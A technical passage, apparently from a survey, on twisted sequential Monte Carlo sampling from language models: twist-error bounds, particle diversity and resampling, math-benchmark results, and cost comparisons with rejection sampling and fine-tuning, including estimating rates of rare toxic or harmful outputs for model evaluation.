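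The last row shows how quickly the requirements grow. Over 100 tokens, a 1% violation of the recursion at every token can make the learned twist differ from the optimal one by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and a 10% violation by a factor of nearly 14,000. Zhu and Lu therefore treat errors of order 1/T as the useful range. In that range, the time needed with the base model as the proposal grows as L⁶T²/δ.

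Under these conditions, errors that do not accumulate appear much more harmful than they are. Suppose every twist value is within a factor of two of the optimal one, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. D is then at most 0.56, and the bound of Golowich and colleagues rises from 2 million particles to 3.1 million. But neighboring values can violate the recursion by a factor of four, and the base-model formula then gives more than 10³⁵⁰ particles. Conversely, if ε is of order 1/T, the accumulated error stays within a constant factor, so D is also bounded. The theorem based on C and D therefore applies to more twists, but the one based on the recursion gives smaller bounds when the twist is very accurate.

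#### How much guidance is necessary

Zhu and Lu also prove lower bounds for any algorithm that can only draw tokens from the base model and look up twist values. In their construction, the first two thirds of a text act as a password. The twist is constant over this part, then rises by a factor of L per token if the password is correct and falls by the same factor if it is not. Texts with the correct password have more than half of the target's probability, but the algorithm gets no information about which password is correct until it has written one. There are L^(2T/3) possible passwords, or about 10²⁰ when L = 2 and T = 100, and the time needed grows at least in proportion to this number.

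If the Bellman error is at most ε, the lower bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2T/3). At 100 tokens this is 575 for ε = 0.1 but only 1.9 for ε = 0.01, where the table gives millions of particles. Under both results, the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with Tε, but the two figures differ greatly at any particular length.

#### Correcting one text at a time

Zhu and Lu also analyze a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which can remove the remaining error without more particles. It generates complete texts one at a time from an approximation of the twisted model. A new text always replaces the current one if its importance weight is higher. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to its weight divided by the current text's weight.

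With ψ(A) = 0.3 and exact draws from the twisted model, "A good" has a weight of 0.12 and "B good" a weight of 0.36. A new "B good" therefore always replaces "A good", while a new "A good" replaces "B good" only a third of the time. The chance of holding a text that starts with A is 67% after one text, 52% after two and 45% after three, and its distance from the target of 40% shrinks by the same factor with each new text. The number of texts needed to reach a distance of δ therefore grows only as log(1/δ), while the number of particles required by the guarantees above grows as 1/δ. However, the texts have to go through the accept-or-reject step one after another, and the result for language models again assumes a Bellman error of order 1/T.

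### The prompt-switching experiments

Golowich and colleagues tested whether twist error and C predict the errors of a small open language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They used the task mentioned earlier, in which one prompt defines the base model and another defines the posterior, so the optimal twist and exact posterior samples are both available.

The total variation distance could not be measured directly, so the experiment computed the average log-probability of each token under both prompts, for the particle sampler's texts and for exact samples, and added up the absolute differences between the two sets of averages. A large total shows that the sampler's distribution differs from the target. A small total is weaker evidence that they match, because different distributions can have the same averages.

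To isolate errors in the twist, they used the same prompt for the base model and the posterior, for example a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. The correct twist is then constant and C is 1. They distorted the twist with the probabilities from a third prompt, which asked for the same scene in another style, such as a news article. The distorted twist favored that style most strongly at the start, and the distortion faded to nothing at the last token.

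The experiment covered 50 styles, with 64-token texts, 32 particles and 200 runs per style. Sampling error tended to be larger for styles with a larger forward KL between the posterior's distribution over prefixes and the twist's intermediate target, measured halfway through the text (correlation 0.81). Three other sets of prompts and a weaker distortion gave similar results.

To isolate the effect of C, they kept the twist exact and used each of 50 restyled prompts to define a posterior. They again used 32 particles, but the texts were 32 tokens long. This test produced the correlation reported earlier between the sampling error and the KL divergence of the posterior from the base model. They used that divergence per token as a proxy for C, which was far too large to compute because it depends on the most extreme token after any prefix.

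A third test varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 under a distorted twist. The sampling error fell as the number of particles rose. It was consistently lower than the error from weighting complete texts from the twisted model without resampling, or from keeping the best of K base-model texts.

These results support the theorem's choice of quantities, but not its numerical bound. The estimated chi-squared divergences were much larger than the number of particles, so the bound exceeded 1 and guaranteed nothing, yet the distorted twists still improved the samples. Golowich and colleagues also acknowledge that they used too few particles to bring the samples' distribution close to the posterior. The experiments therefore show which conditions increase or decrease the error for short texts from one small model. The same paper's mathematics benchmarks show that a smaller sampling error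 does not necessarily lead to more correct answers.

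## Diversity of the samples

A particle sampler can return very similar texts for four reasons. The posterior may be narrow. If the judge accepted only "B good" in the two-word example, a sampler that returned "B good" every time would be exact. The weights may be uneven, so that the final draw nearly always picks one of a few particles even though the others are different. The particles may share an ancestor, so that they all have the opening that resampling copied from it. Finally, a low twist value may eliminate a whole kind of passing text. With ψ(A) = 0.001, for example, the particles could differ in every later word and still almost all start with B.

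A low effective sample size indicates uneven weights, but it doesn't detect shared ancestry, because copies have equal weights just after resampling. Detecting shared ancestry requires a record of which particle each copy came from. Low diversity can also mean either that the posterior is narrow or that the twist discards texts the posterior includes, and we need exact posterior samples to tell which. Samples can also be too diverse, since they should be only as varied as the posterior.

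### Shared ancestry

Suppose K particles have equal weights and the sampler resamples them with K independent draws. A given particle is never drawn with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, so about 63% of the particles (20 out of 32, for example) have descendants after one round. Later rounds can reduce the number of original particles with descendants but cannot increase it.

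We can trace the finished texts backward to estimate how many rounds it takes until they all descend from one particle. Two of the K particles have the same parent with probability 1/K. When j lines of descent remain, j(j − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the next merger is about 2K/(j(j − 1)) rounds further back. Adding these waiting times from j = K down to j = 2 gives 2(K − 1) rounds on average. For 32 particles this is 62 rounds, about half of which pass while only two lines remain. The standard deviation between runs is about 34 rounds.

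This calculation comes from Kingman's coalescent, a model in population genetics. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) gives conditions under which the ancestry of a particle sampler approaches that model as the number of particles grows. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) shows that the expected number of rounds back to the common ancestor grows linearly with the number of particles.

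Uneven weights make the particles' common ancestor more recent. With independent draws, the chance that two new particles copy the same old one is the sum of the squared shares of the total weight, which equals 1 divided by the effective sample size. If the effective sample size stays at 16 for 32 particles, their common ancestor is only about 30 resampling rounds back.

If the sampler resamples at every token, 32 equally weighted particles that finish a 500-token text will typically share about their first 440 tokens. *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) points out that paths with so much shared history take little memory to store, but also that the error in estimates about whole paths typically grows at least quadratically with their length.

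### Many particles, one sample

Suppose the texts in the two-word example continue for another 100 tokens that do not affect the verdict. The twist is perfect, the proposal is the twisted model, and the sampler resamples 32 particles with independent draws at every token. After the first word, about 40% of the particles start with A. The weights are equal, so resampling favors neither word, but chance gradually eliminates one of them. By the end, nearly every run contains only texts that start with A or only texts that start with B.

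A single text from such a run starts with A 40% of the time, which is the correct rate. But all 32 texts together provide little more information about the posterior than one text does. If we estimate the posterior probability of A by the fraction of them that start with A, the standard error is about 48 percentage points, compared with 9 for 32 independent samples.

Separate runs give independent texts, but each run contributes only one, so getting 100 texts with 32 particles per run requires generating 3,200. A single run with 3,200 particles generates the same number of tokens, and the distribution of each text it returns is closer to the posterior. But after 500 rounds of resampling with equal weights, those 3,200 texts would descend from only about 13 of the original particles. Separate runs avoid this loss of diversity, but each text has the larger error of a 32-particle run. Weighting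 each text by its run's Ẑ reduces this error in averages over the runs.

### Resampling less often and less randomly

Shared ancestry depends on the number of resampling rounds, not directly on the number of tokens. If the sampler resamples once every ten tokens, the common ancestor of 32 equally weighted particles is about 620 tokens back instead of 62, so many texts would end before all the particles shared an ancestor. This is an advantage of resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. However, the weights become more unequal between resampling rounds, and the sampler keeps extending particles that it will probably drop. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* describes the extreme case of no resampling, in which the particles share no ancestors but the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with length in most problems.

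An accurate twist eases this trade-off. If the twist is perfect and the proposal is the twisted model, an adaptive sampler never resamples, so all K texts are independent samples from the posterior.

Systematic resampling loses no particles when the weights are equal, whereas independent draws lose 37%. The advantage is much smaller for particles with low weights. A particle with 40% of the average weight disappears 60% of the time under systematic resampling and about 67% of the time under independent draws. However, *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) finds that, in particular edge cases, independent draws can lead to fewer mergers into a common ancestor than stratified or systematic resampling.

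### Flattening the weights

Resampling is most harmful early in a text, when the scores contain little information. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in mathematical reasoning in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They sampled continuations of 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 Math500 problems to estimate how often each partial solution led to a correct answer. The process reward model's scores were consistently higher than these success rates, and they differed enough between particles that a few particles quickly took over the set.

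How the sampler uses the scores contributes to this collapse. In a twisted sampler, each new score replaces the previous one in the weight. The particle filter in this study instead multiplies the weight by the full score at every step. If texts that start with A scored 0.1 and texts that start with B scored 0.6 for three rounds in a row, the twisted sampler would favor B by a factor of 6 and the particle filter by a factor of 216. If the share of A were 40% under the twisted sampler, it would be about 2% under the particle filter, even with correct scores.

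Giannone and colleagues flatten the weights during the first half of the solution whenever the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles. They raise each weight to a power below 1 that decreases as the weights become more uneven. In one of their examples, four particles have 96%, 1%, 2% and 1% of the weight. At the start of a solution, their formula would change these shares to about 52%, 15%, 18% and 15%.

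On AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 problems, flattening raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode from 26.6% to 38.9% when solutions could be up to 12,000 tokens long. Choosing the best of K independent solutions, with no resampling, reached 28.8%, slightly more than the ordinary particle filter's 26.6%. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, flattening made little difference (18.9%, compared with 20.0% without it). On the 128 Math500 problems, flattening raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60% to 66%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model by less than one point.

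They conclude that flattening helps most with few particles, but their AIME results do not clearly support this. They averaged accuracy over runs with 2 to 32 particles for eight combinations of model and exam year. Flattening had the higher average in all eight when they gave more weight to runs with many particles, but in only four when they gave more weight to runs with few.

Flattening also makes the sampler drop poor solutions more slowly. In their timing test with 32 particles, the flattened sampler took 37% longer than the ordinary filter. Flattening also changes the distribution of the samples unless later weights compensate. We can preserve the target distribution by dividing each copy's weight by the factor by which flattening changed its chance of survival. This correction matters less for them because they want one correct answer and return the solution that the process reward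 model scores highest.

### Keeping unequal weights

Ordinary resampling makes all weights equal, which is stricter than necessary. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a resampler called Chopthin that only limits the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, here to about 5.8. Chopthin leaves particles with mid-range weights unchanged, removes some light particles and keeps others with a somewhat higher weight, and splits heavy particles into copies that share the original weight.

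In the earlier example, four particles have 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the weight, and systematic resampling always drops one of the two lightest. Chopthin keeps all four 74% of the time, with weights of about 46%, 25%, 15% and 14%. Otherwise, it drops the lightest and splits the heaviest into two copies with 30% each. A particle's descendants carry its original weight on average, so the target does not change. However, the weights remain uneven, so with 32 particles the effective sample size after resampling is only guaranteed to be at least about 13.

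Ahmadi and colleagues tested Chopthin without a judge, using a target that gives each text a probability proportional to the square of its probability under the base model. They ran three open models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, with 32 particles. The final set contained a correct answer more often with Chopthin than with systematic resampling in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500, Chopthin raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 84.6% to 87.0%, and the average number of distinct final texts from 13.0 to 15.2.

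The accuracy of a single text drawn according to the weights hardly changed, rising in seven combinations, falling in six and staying the same in two. We would expect this, because both resamplers target the same distribution. The additional variety helped when the answer was chosen by a vote over the whole set. Ahmadi and colleagues remove exact duplicates, group texts with equivalent answers and return the answer with the most distinct texts. With this vote, Chopthin was more accurate than systematic resampling in nine combinations and less accurate in four.

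### Rewriting copies

Metropolis–Hastings moves can also restore variety after resampling. They apply the accept-or-reject step described earlier to part of a text, so two identical copies can become different before generation continues.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use such moves in their training-free sampler. After resampling, they look for duplicates with a low reward and redraw the last block of each, which is 512 tokens long for mathematics and 64 for code. They decide whether to accept the new block by sampling two short continuations of each version and comparing the estimated future rewards.

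These moves cannot recover an opening that resampling has eliminated. If both particles in the two-word example start with B, redrawing the second word cannot bring back A as the first word. Redrawing earlier blocks could restore a lost opening, but the sampler would then have to regenerate everything after them.

Their procedure also resamples for one distribution but accepts moves according to another, so the final texts are not guaranteed to follow either. It only moves copies whose reward is below a threshold, so a copy can cross above the threshold but cannot be moved back, which shifts the set toward high rewards.

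With 16 particles and Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 79.0% of the Math500 problems and 87.8% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. The same sampler without the moves and the look-ahead solved 71.0% and 78.7%. On a subset of 82 programming tasks, the simpler sampler stopped improving after 16 particles, at about 73%, while the full method kept improving and reached 94%. The simpler sampler may have stopped improving because its additional particles were near-duplicates. But the two samplers differ in both the moves and the look-ahead, and the results do not include a measure of diversity, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from greater variety.

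### Texts that the twist discards

None of these remedies reliably restores a kind of text that the proposal almost never generates. In the example with ψ(A) = 0.001, 94% of ten-particle runs contain no text starting with A, so systematic resampling and Chopthin have none to preserve in those runs. If we do 100 separate runs and take one text from each, only about 6 start with A.

Keeping all 1,000 particles and their weights gives a better estimate of A's share. About seven particles start with A, each with a weight of about 12, while the others have weights of about 0.12. Together the seven carry about 40% of the total weight, which is the correct share. Texts that start with A are no longer missing, but the weights are uneven and the estimate depends on only about seven texts.

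Flattening the twist in the proposal helps more. If the sampler uses the square root of each twist value, it starts with A 14% of the time instead of 0.7%, and only 22% of ten-particle runs miss A completely. The importance weights still correct the proportions if they are computed from the flattened proposal's probabilities. However, flattening makes the proposal worse when the twist is accurate. With ψ(A) = 0.1, the square root raises the proposal's share of A from the correct 40% to 62%, an error that the weights must then correct.

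### One correct answer or the whole posterior

In the mathematics experiments mentioned earlier, Golowich and colleagues found that a sampler can become better at solving problems while its samples follow the posterior less closely. They used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the twist. Their sampler used systematic resampling on 32 particles after blocks of up to 64 tokens on Math500 and 128 on AIME. They cut each block at its last line break, period or similar mark, because the reward model's scores were often unreliable in the middle of a sentence or formula. At the end, the sampler returned the solution with the highest score.

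The advantage over best-of-K found on Math500 also appeared on most problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over a whole benchmark, which could have hidden many problems on which resampling hurts.

Golowich and colleagues varied the twist's faithfulness by changing its sharpness on ten Math500 problems. With sharper twists, a randomly chosen final particle was often more accurate, even though the chi-squared divergence was larger. The researchers suspect that a sharp twist is better at removing incorrect partial solutions but also removes some correct ones.

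The two-word example shows how this can happen. Suppose the sampler has many particles and resamples after the first word using a power of the optimal twist. It then draws the second word from the base model and does not check the result, because the correct answer to a new problem is not available.

| Power of the twist | Share of A after resampling | Chi-squared divergence | Texts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
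| 0 (no twist) | 80% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 (optimal twist) | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 51 | 60% |

The optimal twist matches the posterior's distribution of prefixes, but squaring it produces more passing texts because it moves particles to the opening that is more likely to lead to a pass. The divergence is the same with no twist and with the squared twist, although the pass rates are 20% and 55%, respectively. The divergence measures how much the sampler underrepresents parts of the posterior, regardless of whether this lowers or raises the pass rate.

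Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, drop the judge altogether. Their intrinsic particle filtering gives more weight to particles whose recent tokens the model chose with little uncertainty, as measured by entropy. They acknowledge that these weights are heuristic. They tested the method with 16 particles on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from each of three years. It resampled at about 20% of the steps. The share of correct solutions, averaged over ten repetitions, rose from 17.0% to 22.8% for 2024, from 4.9% to 8.3% for 2025 and from 5.6% to 14.7% for 2026.

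The results also varied more between repetitions with resampling. On the 2026 problems, accuracy ranged from 4.9% to 26.3% with resampling, compared with 2.0% to 10.5% for independent solutions. Shared ancestry would produce this pattern, because particles with the same opening tend to be right or wrong together.

Diversity matters when a later step chooses among the particles. If each of 32 independent solutions is correct with probability 5%, the chance that at least one is correct is 81%. Suppose resampling raises the average accuracy to 40%, but all 32 particles in a run are right or wrong together. A randomly chosen solution is then eight times as likely to be correct, but the chance that the set contains a correct solution falls to 40%. Resampling is therefore better for a user who has to accept one unchecked answer, while independent sampling is better when a reliable checker is available.

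Sharper twists helped on Math500 and flattened weights helped on AIME, but these results may therefore be compatible. Golowich and colleagues measured the accuracy of a random particle, while the 2025 flattening method returned the best-scoring particle, and selecting the best particle benefits more from variety. The AIME solutions were also longer, and the method flattened weights only during the first half of each solution, when the scores are least informative. No experiment has varied sharpness separately for early and late tokens while measuring both accuracy and distance from the posterior.

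Losing the laborious solutions that start with A does no harm in a mathematics problem if the solutions that start with B reach the same answer. The loss matters when the condition is that a model's reply is harmful and the purpose is to learn how the model fails, because the samples then miss 40% of the failures.

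## Cost compared with other ways to get the same samples

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can return a text with a rare property using far less computation than rejection sampling, but the twist must be trained first. A fair comparison therefore needs two figures for each method, the computation to build the sampler once and the computation for each text it returns. Both figures below are in units of the computation the base model needs to generate one complete text.

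### Building the sampler

Rejection sampling and best-of-K need no preparation, while training a twist requires generating many texts, getting the judge's verdict on each and computing gradients. For their rare toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues ran 5,000 updates with 1,000 texts each, a total of 5 million texts and as many verdicts. When φ was the classifier's probability instead of a strict threshold, they used about 205,000 texts. Training took at most nine hours on one GPU for each method, and generating the texts took more of that time than updating the network. But the texts were only 10 to 20 tokens long, and the base models were small.

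Finding good training settings takes more computation. Before running their benchmark, Xun and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for CTL on two practice tasks, running each combination twice per task with about a million inferences per run. The benchmark does not count these roughly 36 million inferences toward the method's total.

Fine-tuning on exact posterior samples shifts compute from training to collecting the samples. At Z = 10⁻⁵, collecting 300 samples by rejection takes 30 million draws. Training can then reuse those samples for many passes.

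### Drawing a text

At every token, the particle sampler runs the base model on K prefixes and evaluates the twist. Zhao and colleagues found that using a small network on top of the base model's last vector as the twist added little computation, while using a separate transformer roughly doubled the total. At the end, the judge scores all K texts, but the sampler returns only one of them as an independent sample.

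Elapsed time grows more slowly than K because a GPU generating a single text spends most of its time reading the network's weights from memory, and one read can serve many texts at once. Golowich and colleagues point out that the particle method needs about T sequential steps when the particles run in parallel, whereas VGB, the backtracking sampler, needs at least on the order of T².

Resampling adds overhead. A simple program might copy much of the transformer's key-value cache whenever it resamples. This cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to process the prefix again. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 16-bit precision, it takes 128 kilobytes per token, or about 2 gigabytes for 32 particles of 500 tokens. Letting particles share one stored copy of their common prefix avoids most of the copying.

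The particles also have to wait for one another, because the sampler needs all their weights before it can resample. If one text runs to 1,000 tokens and the others end after 200, most of the batch sits idle for the remaining 800. Rejection sampling draws each text independently, so a server can start a new text as soon as one ends, and a user can spread 100,000 draws over any number of machines.

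| Method | Preparation | Texts generated per returned text | Judge calls per returned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | None | 1/Z on average | 1/Z on average |
| Best-of-K | None | K | K |
| Greedy token reweighting | Train a twist | 1 | 0 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Train a twist | K | K |
| Fine-tuned model | Collect texts and train | 1 | 0 |

Texts from token reweighting or a fine-tuned model can fail the check. If the user checks every text and keeps only those that pass, both numbers in the row become 1 divided by the pass rate. At a pass rate of 40%, each text kept requires an average of 2.5 generated texts and 2.5 verdicts, still far fewer than 32.

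With a pass/fail judge, best-of-K amounts to rejection sampling that stops after K draws. If any of the K texts pass, a random choice among those that pass is an exact posterior sample. With K = 32 and Z = 0.20, at least one text passes in 99.9% of runs, so training a twist would be pointless. With the same K and Z = 10⁻⁵, at least one passes in only 0.03% of runs.

### When training pays for itself

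Suppose Z = 10⁻⁵, so that rejection sampling needs 100,000 draws per sample. For the twist, assume the 5 million training texts of the toxic-story experiment and count two units for each, one to generate it and one for scoring and gradients. Building the sampler then costs 10 million units. With K = 32 and a small twist network that adds 10% to each forward pass, every returned text costs about 35 units. If verdicts are free, the number of samples that repays the training is

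10,000,000 / (100,000 − 35) ≈ 100

| Samples needed | Rejection sampling | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 10.4 million |

The break-even point hardly depends on the number of particles. It is 101 samples with K = 1,000 and 112 with K = 10,000. Self-distillation, which Kim and colleagues use to reduce the number of particles needed, would therefore save little unless the user wanted very many samples.

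The twist compares better with rejection sampling when judging a text takes more units. If judging a text takes as many units as generating one, rejection sampling uses 200,000 units per sample and training the twist uses 15 million, so training breaks even at 75 samples. As judging takes more units, the break-even point approaches 50 samples, the number of passing texts that rejection sampling would find among 5 million draws.

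For a more common outcome, the advantage can disappear. At Z = 0.01, rejection sampling needs an average of only 100 draws per accepted sample. If the twist is trained on 205,000 texts, as for the easier toxicity target, and sampling uses 32 particles, twisted SMC needs about 6,300 samples before its total compute, including training, falls below that of rejection sampling. It needs about 11,400 if the twist is a separate transformer that doubles the compute for sampling. With 100 particles, its total compute never falls below that of rejection sampling.

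These figures assume that training succeeds and that 32 particles bring the samples close enough to the posterior. If half of all training runs failed, the break-even point in the first example would double to 200. Rejection sampling has neither risk, and it produces 100 exact samples in its first 10 million units.

### A benchmark of fidelity and cost

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure how close different methods get to the posterior for a given amount of compute spent building them. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B and 20 short prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. They tested seven behaviors that a text search can recognize: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a swear word, a mention of goblins, a phrase such as "it's not X, it's Y", and a word repeated three times in a row.

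Of the 140 prompt-behavior pairs, 108 had at least 500 passing responses in the corpus of one billion labeled responses. For each behavior, Xun and colleagues chose the pairs with the lowest, median and highest Z. This gave 21 tasks, with Z ranging from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

A submitted sampler has to pass the judge at least 10% of the time and may use at most two inferences per generated text. The compute used to build the sampler is also measured in inferences. Generating a text, computing its probability and taking a gradient step on it each count as one inference, which matches the actual computation to within a factor of two. Calls to other models are not counted, so the benchmark understates the compute used by methods in which a language model writes prompts. A method whose sampler passes less than 10% of the time gets the scores of a single-text sampler.

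The methods that need little compute do not change the model's weights. One uses a language model to write up to 131,072 candidate system prompts per task, then selects the prompt whose outputs seem closest to the posterior. A variant mixes 16 of the best prompts. Another method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations.

Among the training methods, plain fine-tuning uses rejection samples from the base model. The others, including CTL, two versions of DPG, and GFlowNet fine-tuning, learn mostly from texts generated by the sampler they are training, and more of these texts should pass as the sampler improves. GFlowNet fine-tuning trains a model to produce each passing text with probability proportional to its probability under the base model. A related method, generation with distributional control (GDC), fine-tunes on weighted texts from an earlier version of the model.

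Prompting and steering improved little beyond 100,000 inferences and remained far from the posterior. Mixing prompts lowered forward KL but not reverse KL. Steering met the 10% rule on 12 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Fine-tuning kept improving with more computation and caught up with prompting and steering after about a million inferences. The only earlier training method to beat it with the same amount of computation was GFlowNet, whose reverse KL at its largest budget was lower by less than one standard error.

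The table gives the averages at about 500,000 inferences, with three runs per task.

| Method | Failed runs, of 63 | Capped forward KL | Reverse KL | Median pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| CTL | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| DPG (forward KL version) | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

All the failures occurred on tasks with Z below 1%, and most on tasks with Z below 1 in 10,000, where the earlier methods find few passes to learn from. The 10% rule does not explain CTL's result, because CTL's divergences stayed about the same, at 18.7 and 20.0, when Xun and colleagues lowered the required pass rate to 1%. The same change reduced the divergences of plain fine-tuning to 4.6 and 7.4.

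Fine-tuning worked with small training sets, with a median of 304 passing texts at a million inferences and 1,221 at four million. The fine-tuned models had lower divergences than a sampler that repeats the training texts, so they had generalized beyond those texts.

Even the best result is far from exact. Xun and colleagues estimated Z by importance sampling with 960 texts from each sampler. The estimates from plain fine-tuning at its largest budget were typically off by a factor of about four, and those from the best prompting methods by a factor of 20 to 90. They conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful.

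#### Larger models and a language model as judge

Xun and colleagues tested the training-free methods on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, using two tasks for each model. Divergences from the posterior were again high. Steering did better than a direct instruction on Gemma, but only on two behaviors for which it had always met the 10% rule with the small model. Training at this size was too expensive, so the tests don't show whether fine-tuning keeps its advantage on large models.

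They also tested two behaviors that a text search cannot detect: directly encouraging users to kill themselves and falsely claiming to have a body. Qwen3.5-0.8B wrote responses of up to 2,048 tokens, Gemma-4-31B-it judged them, and GPT-6 Sol reviewed the positive verdicts. The behaviors were not especially rare, at about 2 and 9 in 10,000, but every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because the texts were longer.

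Plain fine-tuning reached a 10% pass rate in these tests only late in training, after it had overfitted its 696 and 2,860 examples. When the required pass rate was 1%, it had the lowest divergences in both directions for false claims of a body and the lowest reverse KL for the other behavior. The inference count leaves out the judge, which has about 39 times as many parameters as the model it judges, so judging the texts probably takes more compute than generating them.

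### What the benchmark implies for twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The benchmark tests CTL's twisted model alone, without particles or resampling. Its rules exclude the full method because a sampler must report its probability of producing any given text, which a particle sampler cannot easily compute. A sampler with 32 particles would also use 16 times the permitted computation per returned text.

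Particles could correct some of CTL's errors. For importance sampling, Xun and colleagues give the rule that an accurate estimate of Z requires about e^(forward KL) / (pass rate) texts. Without resampling, roughly that many particles would also bring the returned text close to the posterior. The table applies the rule to the five tasks for which they published individual scores, using one run of each training method at its largest budget.

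| Task | Rejection sampling (1/Z) | CTL | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash, Z = 0.025 | 40 | 14 | 8 |
| Goblin, Z = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,000 | 12,000 | 50 |
| Swear word, Z = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | 800 million | 120 |
| ChatGPT, Z = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 24 billion | 34 |
| Swear word, Z = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 56,000 | 160,000 | 5,000 |

On the em-dash task, a few particles would probably be enough. On the four rarer tasks, weighting CTL's texts would take more draws than rejection sampling, which needs no training. The largest numbers are rough because the rule assumes similar errors across the posterior. A forward KL of 20 can also mean that the sampler covers half of the posterior well and almost never produces the rest.

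Resampling could reduce these numbers, and so could drawing tokens from the base model or a flatter proposal. The benchmark provides some support for a flatter proposal, since mixing a sampler's next-token probabilities with the base model's lowered both divergences for every method that Xun and colleagues tried it on. But the particles would still depend on the same twist, and in these tests CTL learned poor twists for rare outcomes.

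The conditions were also hard for CTL because it received only pass/fail labels, which bring back the cold-start problem. Its twist was a small network on top of a frozen model, whereas fine-tuning could change the last four of the model's 24 layers. In the 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a separate transformer for the twist in the toxicity comparison because it performed well there. The 50-token limit, however, probably helped CTL.

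#### The 2024 result in favor of CTL

Zhao and colleagues concluded that CTL may be preferable when exact posterior samples are unavailable. Xun and colleagues note that the comparison behind this conclusion gave CTL a graded score instead of pass/fail labels. The graded toxicity target was also much easier than most of the benchmark's tasks, with an acceptance rate of about 1%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained CTL and DPG on equal numbers of exact or approximate posterior samples, and the results agree better with the benchmark. With exact samples, DPG amounts to plain fine-tuning. The table gives the forward KL on toxic stories.

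| Training samples | CTL | DPG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.68 | 1.50 |
| Approximate | 3.22 | 2.48 |

Exact samples helped both methods, and DPG did better than CTL with both exact and approximate samples. CTL matched DPG on this task only in the main experiment, where both methods trained for longer on approximate samples. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless considered exact samples impractical for training, because rejection sampling was so slow that it allowed far fewer updates.

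The benchmark weakens that objection. Its fine-tuning runs collected a few hundred exact samples and trained on them repeatedly, so they did not need new samples for each update. At a million inferences, a typical run had made about 800 passes over its training set. This reuse may explain why exact samples were worth collecting even for rare behaviors.

### Tests with the same number of texts

Liu and colleagues compared twisted sequential Monte Carlo and their training-free weighted ensemble as ways to estimate Z, giving every method the same total sampling budget.

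On one toxic-story prompt, the twist was useful for finding toxic stories but not for estimating how common they are. About 1 in 80,000 texts from the base model passed (Z ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻⁵), compared with 45% of the twisted sampler's texts. With a budget of 14,336 texts, the twisted sampler's estimates of Z had a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. Counting the passes among 14,336 ordinary draws would give a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the best version of the weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵.

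The other test used Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests and 1,024 texts per method. The table gives estimates averaged over five runs, with a reference value from 10,000 ordinary draws.

| Type of request | Reference Z | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.31% |

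These outcomes are common enough that ordinary sampling would have worked. For disinformation, 1,024 draws give a standard error of about half a percentage point, much less than the twisted sampler's average error. Only 1.56% of the twisted sampler's texts passed, a smaller share than from the base model, so the twist had probably learned little that was useful. Liu and colleagues also report that the weighted ensemble took less time overall on comparable hardware, because it needed no training.

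Changing the definition of the outcome can require retraining. In another toxicity test, Liu and colleagues trained for a strict threshold, then reused the texts to estimate the probability, Z, of exceeding a lower one. Lowering the threshold raised Z from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the twisted sampler's error grew from 7.5% to 61%. Three versions of the weighted ensemble kept their error within about 2% at the lower threshold. Ordinary draws are just as reusable, since the judge can label them again.

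The break-even count therefore applies separately to each definition of the outcome, unless one twist works for several. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained their infilling network once and used it for 2,000 test passages.

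## The judge's verdict and the property it stands for

Even a perfect posterior sampler can return mostly unwanted texts. Conditioning on the judge's verdict multiplies the probability of every passing completion by the same factor, including those that pass by mistake.

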